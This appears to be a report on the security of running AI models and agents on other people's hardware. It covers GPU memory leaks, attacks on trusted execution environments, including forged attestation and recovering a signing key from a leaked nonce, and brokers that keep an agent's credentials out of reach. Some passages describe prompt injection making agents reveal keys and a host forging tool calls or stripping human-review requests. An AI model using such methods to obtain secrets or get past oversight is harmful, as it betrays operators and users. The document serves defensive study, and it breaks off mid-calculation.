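Programs that share a graphics processor can sometimes read each other's data. The best-known case is LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. Some graphics processors did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so an attacker's program could start immediately after part of another program's calculation and copy the data left there.

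On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the flaw leaked about 5.5 MB each time. Over one reply from a model with 7 billion parameters, it leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the reply accurately. The flaw affected processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it in NVIDIA's. Apple had fixed its M3 chips by the time of the disclosure, but the MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable. Darkbloom accepts Macs from the M1 onwards if they run macOS 27, so retesting the older chips would be useful.

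LeftoverLocals puts the owner's conversations with a local model at risk if a customer's program has access to the same graphics processor while the owner is chatting. The attack requires a program on that processor, so a customer who only sends prompts can't run it. It is therefore a greater concern for networks that accept containers than for Darkbloom's ordinary inference service.

A later attack, GPUHammer, damages data instead of reading it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, could flip bits in another program's data by rapidly accessing nearby rows of memory. One flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which many consumer cards lack.

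Bleeding Llama may be the more practical threat because it doesn't depend on a particular processor. When one Ollama process serves both the owner and other people, everyone's text passes through it. Darkbloom can also serve both the owner and strangers on one Mac. Its installation guide describes this as the default on first start, while the quickstart describes a question that lets the owner choose. An owner who wants to keep their own requests separate from strangers' requests should select a mode explicitly.

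### Inspection against privacy

A customer the owner doesn't know might use the machine to attack a website or produce illegal images, so the owner has good reason to want to see what the workload is doing. The customer has equally good reason to hide the workload, because an owner who can search prompts for signs of a crime can also search them for passwords.

| System | Who can use the machine | What the owner can see | What protects the owner |
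|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Machines that people have paired | Prompts and a list of jobs | Trust between members |
| Buzz | Members of a community, if the owner opts in | Prompts and replies | Membership and lists of permitted users |
| Darkbloom inference | Customers of the network | Neither prompts nor replies, if its protections hold | Customers send requests, not programs |
| Umbra | Customers of the network | Neither prompts nor replies, if its protections hold | The owner approves each public model |

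PAIR and Buzz largely avoid the conflict by relying on trust between members. Block compares Buzz to neighbours who lend each other power tools. Trust works for a small group, but a large community may have members the owner has never met. The owner could read their prompts to look for abuse, but few people would want to spend their time on that.

Darkbloom favors the customer over the owner, because its lock on the provider program also stops the owner from checking what the program does with their computer. The owner can read the published source code, but the network accepts only an approved copy that Darkbloom has signed. If the owner turns off macOS protections to investigate, the coordinator stops sending work to that Mac because its settings have changed.

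Darkbloom used to have owners enrol their Macs in device management, a system designed for companies that manage employees' computers. This was meant to give customers independent evidence of a Mac's security settings, but it required owners to accept remote management of a personal computer. Dropping the system removed that burden but left customers with a weaker check. Owners who joined before the change should confirm that the old management profile is gone.

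For plain inference, limiting what the workload can do removes much of the owner's reason to read it. If the program can only receive and return text, a harmful prompt doesn't endanger the owner's files. Umbra also lets owners approve the public models they run, though an approved model can still answer a harmful request. Protecting the owner without reading the job is harder on a tool host, where commands need files and network access to be useful. An owner could block most destinations and record which addresses the job contacts without reading the contents, but the job can still misuse a site the owner has allowed.

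Darkbloom's coordinator already decrypts every request, so it could also check for abuse. This would keep prompts hidden from the Mac's owner, but customers would have to trust Eigen Labs with more. Darkbloom's existing logs could help an owner show that a request came from somebody else, although they wouldn't show what the request contained.

### Legal exposure

Little is known about the legal position of someone who rents out a machine that runs another person's agent. The closest cases involve people who shared an internet connection. In *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a shop owner who offered open Wi-Fi did not have to pay damages for a user's copyright infringement, but that a court could order him to protect the network with a password. In 2014 an Austrian court convicted William Weber, who ran servers for the anonymity network Tor, of complicity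 in distributing child abuse images that passed through them.

Neither case settles what happens when a person's computer writes the text or runs the program. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting services from liability for customers' illegal content if they don't know about it and act promptly when they find out. Renting out a Mac may or may not count as hosting. If it does, an owner who can't see the workload may be safer than one who can see it and ignores a problem.

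Running an agent's tools puts the machine's owner at more immediate risk than running only its inference. If an agent attacks a website from a rented PC, the website's records show the owner's IP address, and an investigation may start there. The owner would have to explain traffic they couldn't inspect, and might need the rental company's records to do so. If the PC runs only inference, it sends the model's text back through the network, and any attack comes from the machine that acts on that text.

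Under EU law, a company that has another party process personal data for it needs a contract with that party, known as a processor. The owner of a Mac might count as a processor even if the software stops them from reading the data. An operator can hardly check the arrangement if the coordinator chooses the Mac and never reveals who owns it.

Employees who let others run jobs on a work computer also need their employer's permission. A firm that sets up PAIR on its workstations has presumably given that permission. An employee who adds a company laptop to Darkbloom without asking brings strangers' jobs onto a machine that holds the firm's files, and the firm may hold the employee responsible for a leak.

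## Attested hardware and what physical possession does to it

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor blocks other software, including the administrator's, from accessing a program's memory. Most designs also encrypt the data before it leaves the chip. Darkbloom's coordinator and the AEGIS router run in TEEs in cloud companies' data centres. TEEs protect much less when the machine's owner can open the case. In October 2025, researchers showed that a hobbyist with less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers.

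### How a secret reaches an attested machine

Suppose a vendor wants to run its private model on a hospital's server. It can leave the encrypted weights on an ordinary disk, but it has to get the decryption key to its own inference program without showing the key to the hospital's administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a procedure for this:

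1. The vendor builds the inference program into an image and calculates its measurement, which is a hash of the image.
2. When the server starts the image, the hardware isolates its memory and measures what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
4. The hardware signs a document, often called a quote, that contains the measurement and the program's public key. A chain of certificates links the signature to the processor's manufacturer.
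5. The vendor's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. If both are right, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the quote, so that only this program can open it.

A client can protect a prompt in the same way, by checking the quote and encrypting the prompt with the public key in the quote. If an administrator modifies the program to save every prompt, the program's measurement changes and the client does not send anything.

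The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the image was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party rebuild the image and compare hashes, as AEGIS allows. If only the vendor builds the image, the hospital can't rule out a hidden function that leaks patients' data.

The key server needs as much protection as the TEE. If the vendor keeps it in a cloud account, an intruder with administrator rights there can edit one policy and obtain the key. If the key server still accepts the measurement of an old image with a known security hole, an attacker can start that image, break into it and collect the key.

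TEEs also differ in how much they enclose. Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine can hold an existing agent with little rewriting, but the client has to trust everything inside it. Forough and colleagues warn that an agent's memory service, tools and graphics processor can lie outside the boundary even when inference is inside it. Keeping inference private also doesn't prevent the model from sending a harmful tool call.

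### Adding a graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. Some graphics processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect data sent to these processors. The main processor's TEE can encrypt data for the graphics processor's TEE, or a client can encrypt data directly for the graphics processor so that no program on the main processor ever reads it.

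An accelerator without a TEE can be attached to the TEE on the main processor, with hardware rules that block other programs from accessing the accelerator. Data then crosses the connection between the two chips unencrypted, and by the paper's own account this approach "is not airtight". It also does not cover the links between accelerators. A model too big for one accelerator sends activations over those links, which can reveal the prompt.

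The protection slows a large model only slightly. Hazy Research timed an H100 on Microsoft's Azure cloud with its confidential mode on and off. With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the mode added less than 1% to the response time. At the batch sizes typical of online chat, it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by about 4.6% and a 3-billion-parameter model by 28.5%. The slowdown comes from encrypting all instructions and data that pass between the processors, which takes up a larger share of the time for a small model because its calculations finish sooner. The slowdown also grew significantly when the machine handled 32 or more requests together, as a busy host might.

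Checking the attestation took another two to six seconds at the start of each chat. An agent that does ten tasks a day, with one check per task, would lose at most a minute a day. For single requests, the overhead shrank as prompts grew, but Hazy Research didn't test anything as long as an agent's 100,000-token context.

The design was meant to remove the need to trust the cloud company, but the demonstration ran on Azure, whose virtual machine software is closed, so users still had to trust Microsoft. The attack that made it much harder to avoid trusting data-centre staff came five months later.

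### AgenTEE

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) protects a whole agent on its user's own device. The user trusts the device, but the companies that supply the model and the agent's code don't want the user to copy either. A vendor whose software runs on a customer's server is in a similar position.

AgenTEE uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which can run several protected virtual machines, called realms, beside an ordinary operating system. The agent runtime, the model and each outside application run in separate realms. Each realm starts from a public image and receives its private weights, prompts or code only after proving to its supplier what it is running. The realms check one another's attestations before exchanging data through shared memory that the operating system can't read. The design depends on a monitor of about 27,000 lines of code but doesn't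 need to trust the hypervisor, which has about 300,000.

The extra isolation slowed the agents by less than 5.15% compared with ordinary programs on the same board. The tests were very slow in absolute terms, with a trip-planning request to a one-billion-parameter Llama model taking 485 seconds, up from 462. Arm processors with CCA were not yet on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a cheap board with a prototype version of CCA and no graphics acceleration. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, still had to use an emulator for CCA that September. The AgenTEE tests covered only the exchange between the agent and the model, so the overhead of protected tool calls is unknown.

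AgenTEE excludes physical attacks from its threat model, although the person it hides the model from has physical possession of the device. It may stop a user who installs a modified operating system, but it offers no guarantee against a determined competitor who buys the device to take it apart.

### An audit of a live service

Attestation can also fall short when nobody attacks the hardware. In 2026 the programmer Juraj Bednar audited the encrypted tier of Venice, an AI service. He had written a proxy that checks Venice's attestation and encrypts prompts on the user's computer. His *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes how a prompt travels to a gateway that the company Phala runs in an Intel TDX machine. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it to an attested router, which sends it to a machine with a graphics processor. The user checks only the gateway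 directly and relies on the gateway's code to check the next machine.

The chain existed and the quotes were valid, but Bednar found several gaps:

- The gateway used a development image that assembled its code at startup with the help of a stored cache. The attestation therefore didn't identify the exact code that handled a prompt.
- Someone could have added a key for remote root access to the gateway, and the attestation would not have revealed it.
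- The settings permitted public logs and detailed error messages, which could include pieces of failed requests.
- The gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine, but a failed check did not stop the prompt on Venice's route.
- The measurements left out the software that served the model and the model's weights, so a customer couldn't tell from them which model had answered.

Bednar didn't find that anyone had read a prompt, and he still thinks the service offers much more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise. The possible root key weakens that evidence the most, because a person with root access inside the gateway could read every prompt while the attestation stayed valid.

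The encrypted tier also works poorly for agents. Venice's interface can't encrypt structured tool calls, so Bednar's proxy has to infer them from the model's plain text, and a coding agent using this method breaks after a few exchanges.

Andrew Miller's public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests private inference providers' attestations every day and scores them on eight layers. It separately reviews things a program can't check, such as backdoors and who controls upgrades. NEAR AI (2026), which sells private inference, admits that the company running the machines usually also checks their attestations. In August it added an Intel service as an independent verifier. This stops NEAR AI from approving its own evidence, but Intel can't verify the model's weights either if the attestation quote leaves them out.

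### Reading encrypted memory with TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, shows how someone who taps the wires between a processor and its memory modules can exploit the data passing between them even though it is encrypted. Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. An observer can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise it when it appears again.

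Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and passes signals to a recording device. An earlier research team had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang's team spent under $1,000 on second-hand parts, which they assembled with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored module. They also repeatedly emptied the processor's cache so that the data had to travel over the wires, and paused the protected program at the right moments. The attack therefore requires administrator rights as well as physical possession. The owner of a rented server has both, but a thief with brief access to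 someone else's machine may lack administrator rights.

Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which each server uses to certify the keys that sign its quotes. The signature method, ECDSA, picks a secret random number k for each signature and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program prepares a table of multiples and looks up a few bits of k at a time. With four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries. The attacker builds a dictionary of the entries' encrypted forms, recognises which one the program uses at each step, and so learns all of k. An ECDSA signature has two parts, r and s, where

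s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n.

Here z is a hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to get

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n,

which is Intel's certified key for that server. One signature was enough.

With this key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and produce a valid quote for any measurement they chose, without running a TEE. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a developer at the blockchain company Ritual reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

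An attacker who can forge the main processor's attestation can also defeat the graphics processor's. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation from an NVIDIA processor in a different computer and presented it as their own in two applications built on dstack, a framework for running software in TEEs. One of the applications was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's checks while running with no protection. The borrowed attestation was genuine. Presumably only the software on the main processor was supposed to guarantee that the two chips were in the same machine, and a forged quote from the main processor removes that guarantee.

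For an agent's operator, a forged attestation quote is more dangerous than tapped memory. A prompt has too many possible values for a simple dictionary, so reading one from encrypted memory would be slow. A machine owner with a forged quote can get the client to encrypt the prompt to a key the owner controls, then read the prompt, change the reply and return a false tool call.

AMD's chips held up slightly better. They keep the keys that sign attestations out of main memory, and the researchers did not extract those keys, but did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. An owner who steals the key that identifies a server to its clients could impersonate that server. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the wires.

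A related attack, WireTap, had appeared a month earlier. It broke SGX on older servers with DDR4 memory in less than 45 minutes, also for under $1,000. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises privacy, and received the network's secret seed. A third attack from the same autumn, Battering RAM, lets the attacker alter what SGX protects as well as read it. Intel (2025) explains that the attacker does this with an interposer that makes different addresses lead to the same memory.

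### Out of scope

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position and said the researchers had extended their work to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change how these processors encrypt memory.

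Intel's SGX for PCs already used a safer method, which varied the encryption each time it wrote data, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up the stronger guarantees so that its server TEEs could protect up to a terabyte. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company, whose data centres have guards and cameras and whose business depends on customers' trust, but it leaves very little protection when the adversary owns the building. In the hospital example, a dishonest administrator could extract the server's key, forge a quote and get the vendor's key server to send the decryption key for the weights, while the installation looked normal to the vendor. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which uses TEEs to examine private software without revealing it, therefore recommends a neutral host, so that neither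 the software's developer nor anyone who wants to steal it has physical access to the machine.

Bednar's audit understates this problem. He writes that breaking an enclave requires a security bug or the chip maker's collusion, and that users can distrust affected hardware until it is fixed. But no fix is coming for TEE.fail, and the gateway he audited runs on dstack, one of the systems the researchers defeated.

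Most machines in marketplaces for idle computers lack even this level of protection. TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors, and Intel has discontinued the PC version of SGX. Macs have Secure Enclave keys, but those don't encrypt the memory that holds a prompt. The Ritual developer rates Darkbloom's isolation as roughly comparable to that of a hardened Linux container.

### A software attack on AMD's root key

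An attack from May 2026 works without opening the server's case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys. They tested the attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker needs control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, both of which a server's owner normally has.

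AMD had tried to make old firmware harmless. Each firmware version has a number from 0 to 255. The chip starts with a root seed, S₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

Firmware version v receives a key derived from Sᵥ. Someone who breaks into version 5 can hash S₅ to get S₄, but can't reverse the hash to get S₆. A client can therefore require version 6 or later to avoid being exposed to the flaw in version 5. The scheme fails if somebody obtains the root seed, because every other value is derived from it.

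Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from changing them. They recovered the seed bit by bit by altering the fuses and observing the effect. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including a fully updated one.

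AMD published a notice about the first step but replied that the second needed no action, since it depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed. That reply is hard to accept, because the version numbers exist so that an old flaw stops mattering once clients demand new firmware, and the attack defeats that protection. The code that loads the old firmware is also fixed in the chip and can't be updated. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, so a cautious client can refuse that generation and accept later ones.

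Other recent attacks on SEV-SNP are easier to manage than TEE.fail, which attestation does not reveal. StackWarp, also from 2026, lets a malicious host corrupt a protected program through a flaw in how the processor handles its stack. AMD has issued updates for flaws of this kind and raised the version numbers, so clients can use attestation to identify machines that are still vulnerable.

### Proving who has the machine

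An ordinary quote doesn't show where a machine is, so several groups have tried to add that information. The simplest approach is a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users send secrets only to individual chips known to be in physically secure places. Every processor with a server TEE has a unique identifier, so checking a chip against the list is easy, but deciding who compiles the list is hard.

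According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro already include the company's signature in the attestation to show that the machine is theirs. Nitro has no memory encryption, so it does not protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. Google's TDX machines had no such signature in the first half of 2026, so someone could boot Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a quote that looked as if it came from Google's data centre.

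*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records what software a machine has started. The data centre's owner certifies the TPM, and the client asks for signed measurements from both the processor and the TPM. Some measurements from the two must match because they describe the same software. The client also times the replies, since relaying questions to a machine elsewhere takes longer. DCEA can also show that the hypervisor is unmodified, but each TPM signature takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds.

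Intel's own answer, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), is lighter. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The client checks that the identifier in the machine's quotes matches the one in the statement. Any owner, such as a cloud company or a fleet manager, can sign one without Intel's involvement.

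POE had no working tools when the Ritual developer wrote about it earlier in 2026. Benny_Intel has since announced a program that extracts the identifiers, in a post on Intel's forum titled *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. By September, Sakurai described POE as part of Intel's standard attestation software. The format was still a draft in July, and it covers only SGX and TDX.

An endorsement records who owned the machine when it was signed. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a dishonest data centre could move an endorsed server to an uncontrolled location, where it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired. Endorsements in Intel's program last five years by default, and the draft format has no built-in way to cancel one early, so a server that disappears after one year could keep passing for another four. A factory reset gives the machine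 a new identifier, but a thief has no reason to perform one. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter lifetimes.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies much the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds a list of revoked certificates. Checking took about 5 milliseconds. A client using it with AMD processors should compare the identifier in the report with the one in AMD's certificate, because an attacker with a Milan chip's root seed could forge a report containing any identifier.

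Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which shares its name with Rezabek's paper, visit providers' facilities to confirm that a particular processor is there, then record it in a shared register. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the first ceremony, in which the members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. The register will grow slowly because it depends on individual visits. The alliance has also planned a level that uses DCEA and one with continuous monitoring, but the Ritual developer found neither in operation in 2026.

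### What happens to unknown owners

TEEs had seemed to let an operator use a stranger's computer without knowing anything about the stranger. Under each of these replies, they provide only part of that benefit.

| Reply | Whose word the client relies on | Can an unknown owner take part with their own machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's signature | Microsoft or Amazon | No, only by renting the company's machines |
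| List of approved processors | Whoever compiles the list | Only after approval |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses and a majority of members | Only after a visit or similar proof, and a vote |
| DCEA | The data centre that certifies the TPM | Only by placing the machine in such a data centre |
| POE or TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs | They can sign for themselves, but clients have little reason to care |

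Anyone can issue a certificate under POE and TEE Anchor, which makes them look the most open. But the owner of a gaming PC doesn't become more trustworthy by certifying that the PC is theirs. Similarly, the hospital can truthfully certify that the server is in its basement, but this doesn't reassure the vendor, who is worried because the server is there.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had entry controls besides attestation or added them. Secret Network is the most flexible, since machines hosted on Azure can join without individual approval, while other machines need a vote or a place on a list. The post calls this partly open, and its author has some interest in the label because Ritual is building a network of the same kind. One reader asked whether the argument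 amounted to "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The author replied that the hardware fails when it is in an attacker's hands, and that the cloud companies supply physical custody.

Chips that resist tampering by their owners may eventually exist. Researchers in one programme aim to derive the signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy, and that part alone is a four-year project.

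### The coding agent on an attested server

Suppose the software firm stops using the rented Mac and looks for a server with a TEE. A marketplace offers a cheap one from an unknown owner, with a valid attestation quote from an up-to-date Intel processor and an NVIDIA attestation. The firm's runtime checks both, then sends the source code.

The firm can't tell from the checks whether the owner has an interposer. If the owner has extracted the server's key, the model may be running unprotected on an ordinary machine, where the owner can read each request and rewrite the replies. For someone who expects to earn $10,000 from a forged tool call, $1,000 of equipment plus the price of a suitable server is a modest expense. The owner can also keep using the extracted key after the first theft. The marketplace could limit the damage by refusing two machines with the same processor identifier, since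 all quotes forged with one key identify the same processor.

If the firm instead rents an attested server from a known data centre and checks the provider's endorsement, an attacker needs to get past the guards or recruit an insider to gain physical access. The firm would again have to trust the provider. The TEE still helps, because an intruder who breaks into the provider's systems remotely can't simply read the firm's prompts.

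The office workstation is harder to replace in this way because the employee sits next to it. The firm could move the build tools to a server in a locked room and sign an endorsement for that server's processor. The firm's own signature is useful here because the firm, not the employee, controls the room.

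## Deciding which work and which credentials go to which machine

An operator who has to use some machines they trust less than others can limit the damage a bad one does by choosing what to send to each. For each job, the operator has to ask what the machine's owner could read and what actions the owner could take. Summarising a public software library's manual carries little risk of either kind. Fixing a bug in a private repository exposes the source code, and releasing the fix also gives the owner the power to change live servers.

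Some jobs risk exposing private data, some risk damaging systems, and some risk both. A job that restarts a server reveals almost nothing, but it can take a website down. A model that reads medical records and has no tools can't change anything, but it could expose those records. A scheduler like PAIR's, which chooses machines by their models and load, doesn't distinguish between these jobs. Coding agents are especially hard to place because they carry both risks.

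### A mediator between the model and the action

In September 2026, Microsoft described a pattern for customer-owned hardware in which the model can only recommend actions. A deterministic program outside the model, called a mediator, decides whether each action may run. It has a list of allowed actions, limits their arguments and how often they run, and releases a credential only for an action it has approved.

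The software firm's mediator could let the agent edit files in one repository, run the tests, and request at most two releases a day. Each release request would have to include the hash of a version that had passed its tests on a machine the firm trusts. If the rented Mac's owner sent back a tool call that deployed other code, the release would fail because that code's hash would not be on the mediator's list. This defence doesn't depend on whether the model, a router or the Mac's owner wrote the call, so it works even if the firm can't verify the inference host.

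The agent needs permission to edit files, so the Mac's owner could still alter an edit to weaken a password check. Microsoft accepts that a mediator can't make every permitted action safe, and it recommends independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour for irreversible or high-consequence actions.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* argues that code, not the model, should decide when a person has to review an action, because a malicious prompt could persuade the model not to ask. The owner of a borrowed inference host can bypass review more easily, by deleting the model's request for it from the reply. Microsoft also recommends that an agent's permissions start at zero and expire with the task, and that each agent have its own identity. The operator can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

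Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, also argue for authorizing each tool call instead of granting a broad credential at the start. Their review of 89 sources found two main unsolved problems: runtime enforcement and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. For example, an agent that may refund up to $50 without review could pay out $20,000 in 400 refunds. A mediator can cap the total if it handles every request, but if the operator runs a separate mediator on each borrowed machine, none of them has the full total.

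A worse problem with separate mediators on borrowed machines is that each machine's owner can tamper with the mediator they host. Microsoft wants the mediator attested, but an owner with physical possession of the machine may be able to forge the attestation. The mediator is safest on the operator's own server, although each tool call then requires a network round trip.

### Releasing secrets on fresh evidence

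In Microsoft's pattern, a verifier checks a machine's runtime and the components loaded into it, such as model weights, tool descriptions and search indexes, before the machine receives any secrets. The verifier uses attestation to check the runtime and provenance, a signed record of how each component was built and delivered, to check the components. Both checks are needed because an approved runtime can load a poisoned index, and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine.

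A machine can change after it passes the check, so Microsoft treats each release as a renewable lease. The machine has to keep presenting fresh evidence, and its access ends when the evidence no longer matches the approved state. If the lease lasts an hour and someone tampers with the machine at a random moment, the machine keeps its access for another half hour on average, provided the tampering shows up in the evidence. A shorter lease reduces this time but makes work stop sooner if the verifier goes offline.

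Expiry works much better for credentials than for data. A deployment service can reject an expired token no matter who has a copy, but the operator can't take back source code that a machine's owner has copied. A lease on model weights also fails if the owner has copied them. The operator therefore has to decide whether a machine may have the data before sending any of it.

In Microsoft's pattern, the scheduler also uses evidence to decide where to place work. Darkbloom gives operators some of that evidence only with the reply, too late to affect where the work goes. A scheduler that followed the pattern would first exclude machines without acceptable evidence, then rank the rest by load. If no machine qualified, it would return an error rather than use a less trustworthy one. Operators may be tempted to relax that last rule when the network is busy.

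### Credentials that never reach the tool host

Most agents use bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who has them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends and cover only the resources and operations the job needs. The guidance also warns about systems that check permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker can later exploit the old "allow" decision.

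A short lifetime alone would not have stopped the employee who copied the firm's deployment token. If each token lasted ten minutes and the firm made ten releases a day, a valid token would exist for 100 minutes a day, and a script needs only seconds to use it. Limiting each token to one release hash would have helped more, because the employee couldn't have used it to deploy anything else.

A broker can keep the token off the workstation altogether. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a program that holds an agent's keys and performs the actions that need them. An agent that wants to call a web service goes through these steps:

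1. It opens a session with the broker, which identifies the calling process.
2. It asks for permission to use a particular key at one address, with a request in a fixed format.
3. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session.
4. The agent sends its request with the handle, a sequence number, a one-time random value and a timestamp, so that nobody can replay it.
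5. The broker checks the request, adds the key, contacts the service and removes any credentials from the response.
6. It records the event in a log designed to reveal later changes.

The broker handles commands on remote servers in a similar way. It runs each command itself and checks the server's cryptographic identity, so an attacker can't redirect the connection to another machine with the same name.

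Jin and colleagues tested whether a prompt could make the agent reveal its web key. The two systems that gave the agent direct access leaked the key every time, and CapSeal never did. CapSeal showed no advantage on SSH key leaks or unauthorised actions, because the other two systems had none either. It added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command.

CapSeal runs on the same machine as the agent and assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights there, but the machine's owner has those rights and could read the keys from the broker's memory. The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* (2026) has the same limitation. Its developers had found keys in shell settings and configuration files that any user could read, so they moved the keys to a helper container next to the agent's. This keeps the keys from a hijacked agent but not from the server's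 administrator. If the broker runs on the operator's own server, the tool host never receives the keys, and the extra network delay is short compared with the time the model takes to reply.

Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement for its hosted agents, as *Scaling Managed Agents* explains. The first version ran everything in one container, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose credentials. The agent runtime and the session log are now outside the sandbox where commands run. For custom tools, a proxy fetches tokens from a vault and contacts the outside service. The median wait for the first token also fell by about 60%, because the model can now start without waiting for a container.

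For Git, Anthropic instead uses the repository's access token to set up the sandbox's connection to the repository, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. This is reasonable if Anthropic controls the sandbox, but on someone else's machine the owner could presumably find the token in the connection settings. Anthropic's customers can now run sandboxes on their own infrastructure or with outside companies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that one of these companies, Vercel, offers a firewall that adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox. The customer then has to trust Vercel to protect the credentials.

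A broker prevents theft of the key but not all misuse. While a session is open, the tool host's owner can ask the broker for anything the agent could ask for. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys held in hardware, a separate scope for each service, and human approval of individual actions, which can happen on another device. Approval on a phone would help against a dishonest tool host if the phone showed the request the broker received rather than the tool host's description of it.

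### What private inference leaves open

The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks private inference probably does keep prompts from the company that runs the model, as its designers intended, but he objects that it protects against only that adversary. An agent that can't communicate is of little use, and once it can, the user's privacy depends on what it sends.

Green's example is an agent that arranges a business dinner for six. It learns from the user's messages when the guests are free and that one of them, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. It may also learn that Mike is having an affair. To choose a restaurant, the agent could send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful public model, whose provider would receive them even if the private inference worked perfectly. Green also worries about strangers who trick the agent with malicious emails, and about governments that might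 require agents to report suspected crimes.

In a published comment, a reader disputed Green's account of Apple's planned design for Siri. The reader said that software on the phone decides how to handle each request, that general knowledge comes from an index Apple has built in advance, and that the agents can't access the public internet. The reader hadn't kept links to the sources and wasn't sure how such an agent could book a table. If the comment is accurate, Siri wouldn't make the restaurant search that Green describes. His general argument would still hold, because Apple would have prevented the leak by restricting communication, which private inference alone does not do.

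The software firm could have the same problem on an attested server. The server might prevent its owner from seeing the source code, but the agent could still paste an error message containing a customer's email address into a web search. The firm therefore has to decide which outside services the agent may contact, as well as where the model runs. An agent that reads private code could work without web access and use a local copy of the documentation.

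### Several owners for one task

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains why using more machine owners makes false results easier to detect but secrets harder to keep. When several owners run the same job, one honest owner is enough to expose a false result, but any dishonest owner can leak a secret they all hold.

The 2.1% of routers that injected malicious code in the study by Liu and colleagues provide a figure for a rough calculation. Nobody has measured the rate among owners of idle computers, so applying this figure to them is only an illustration. If an agent sends 50 calls to independently drawn hosts, the chance that at least one call reaches a malicious host is

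1 − (1 − 0.021)^50 ≈ 65%.

If the agent sends one call to three independently drawn hosts, the chance that all three are malicious is

0.021³ ≈ 0.0000093,

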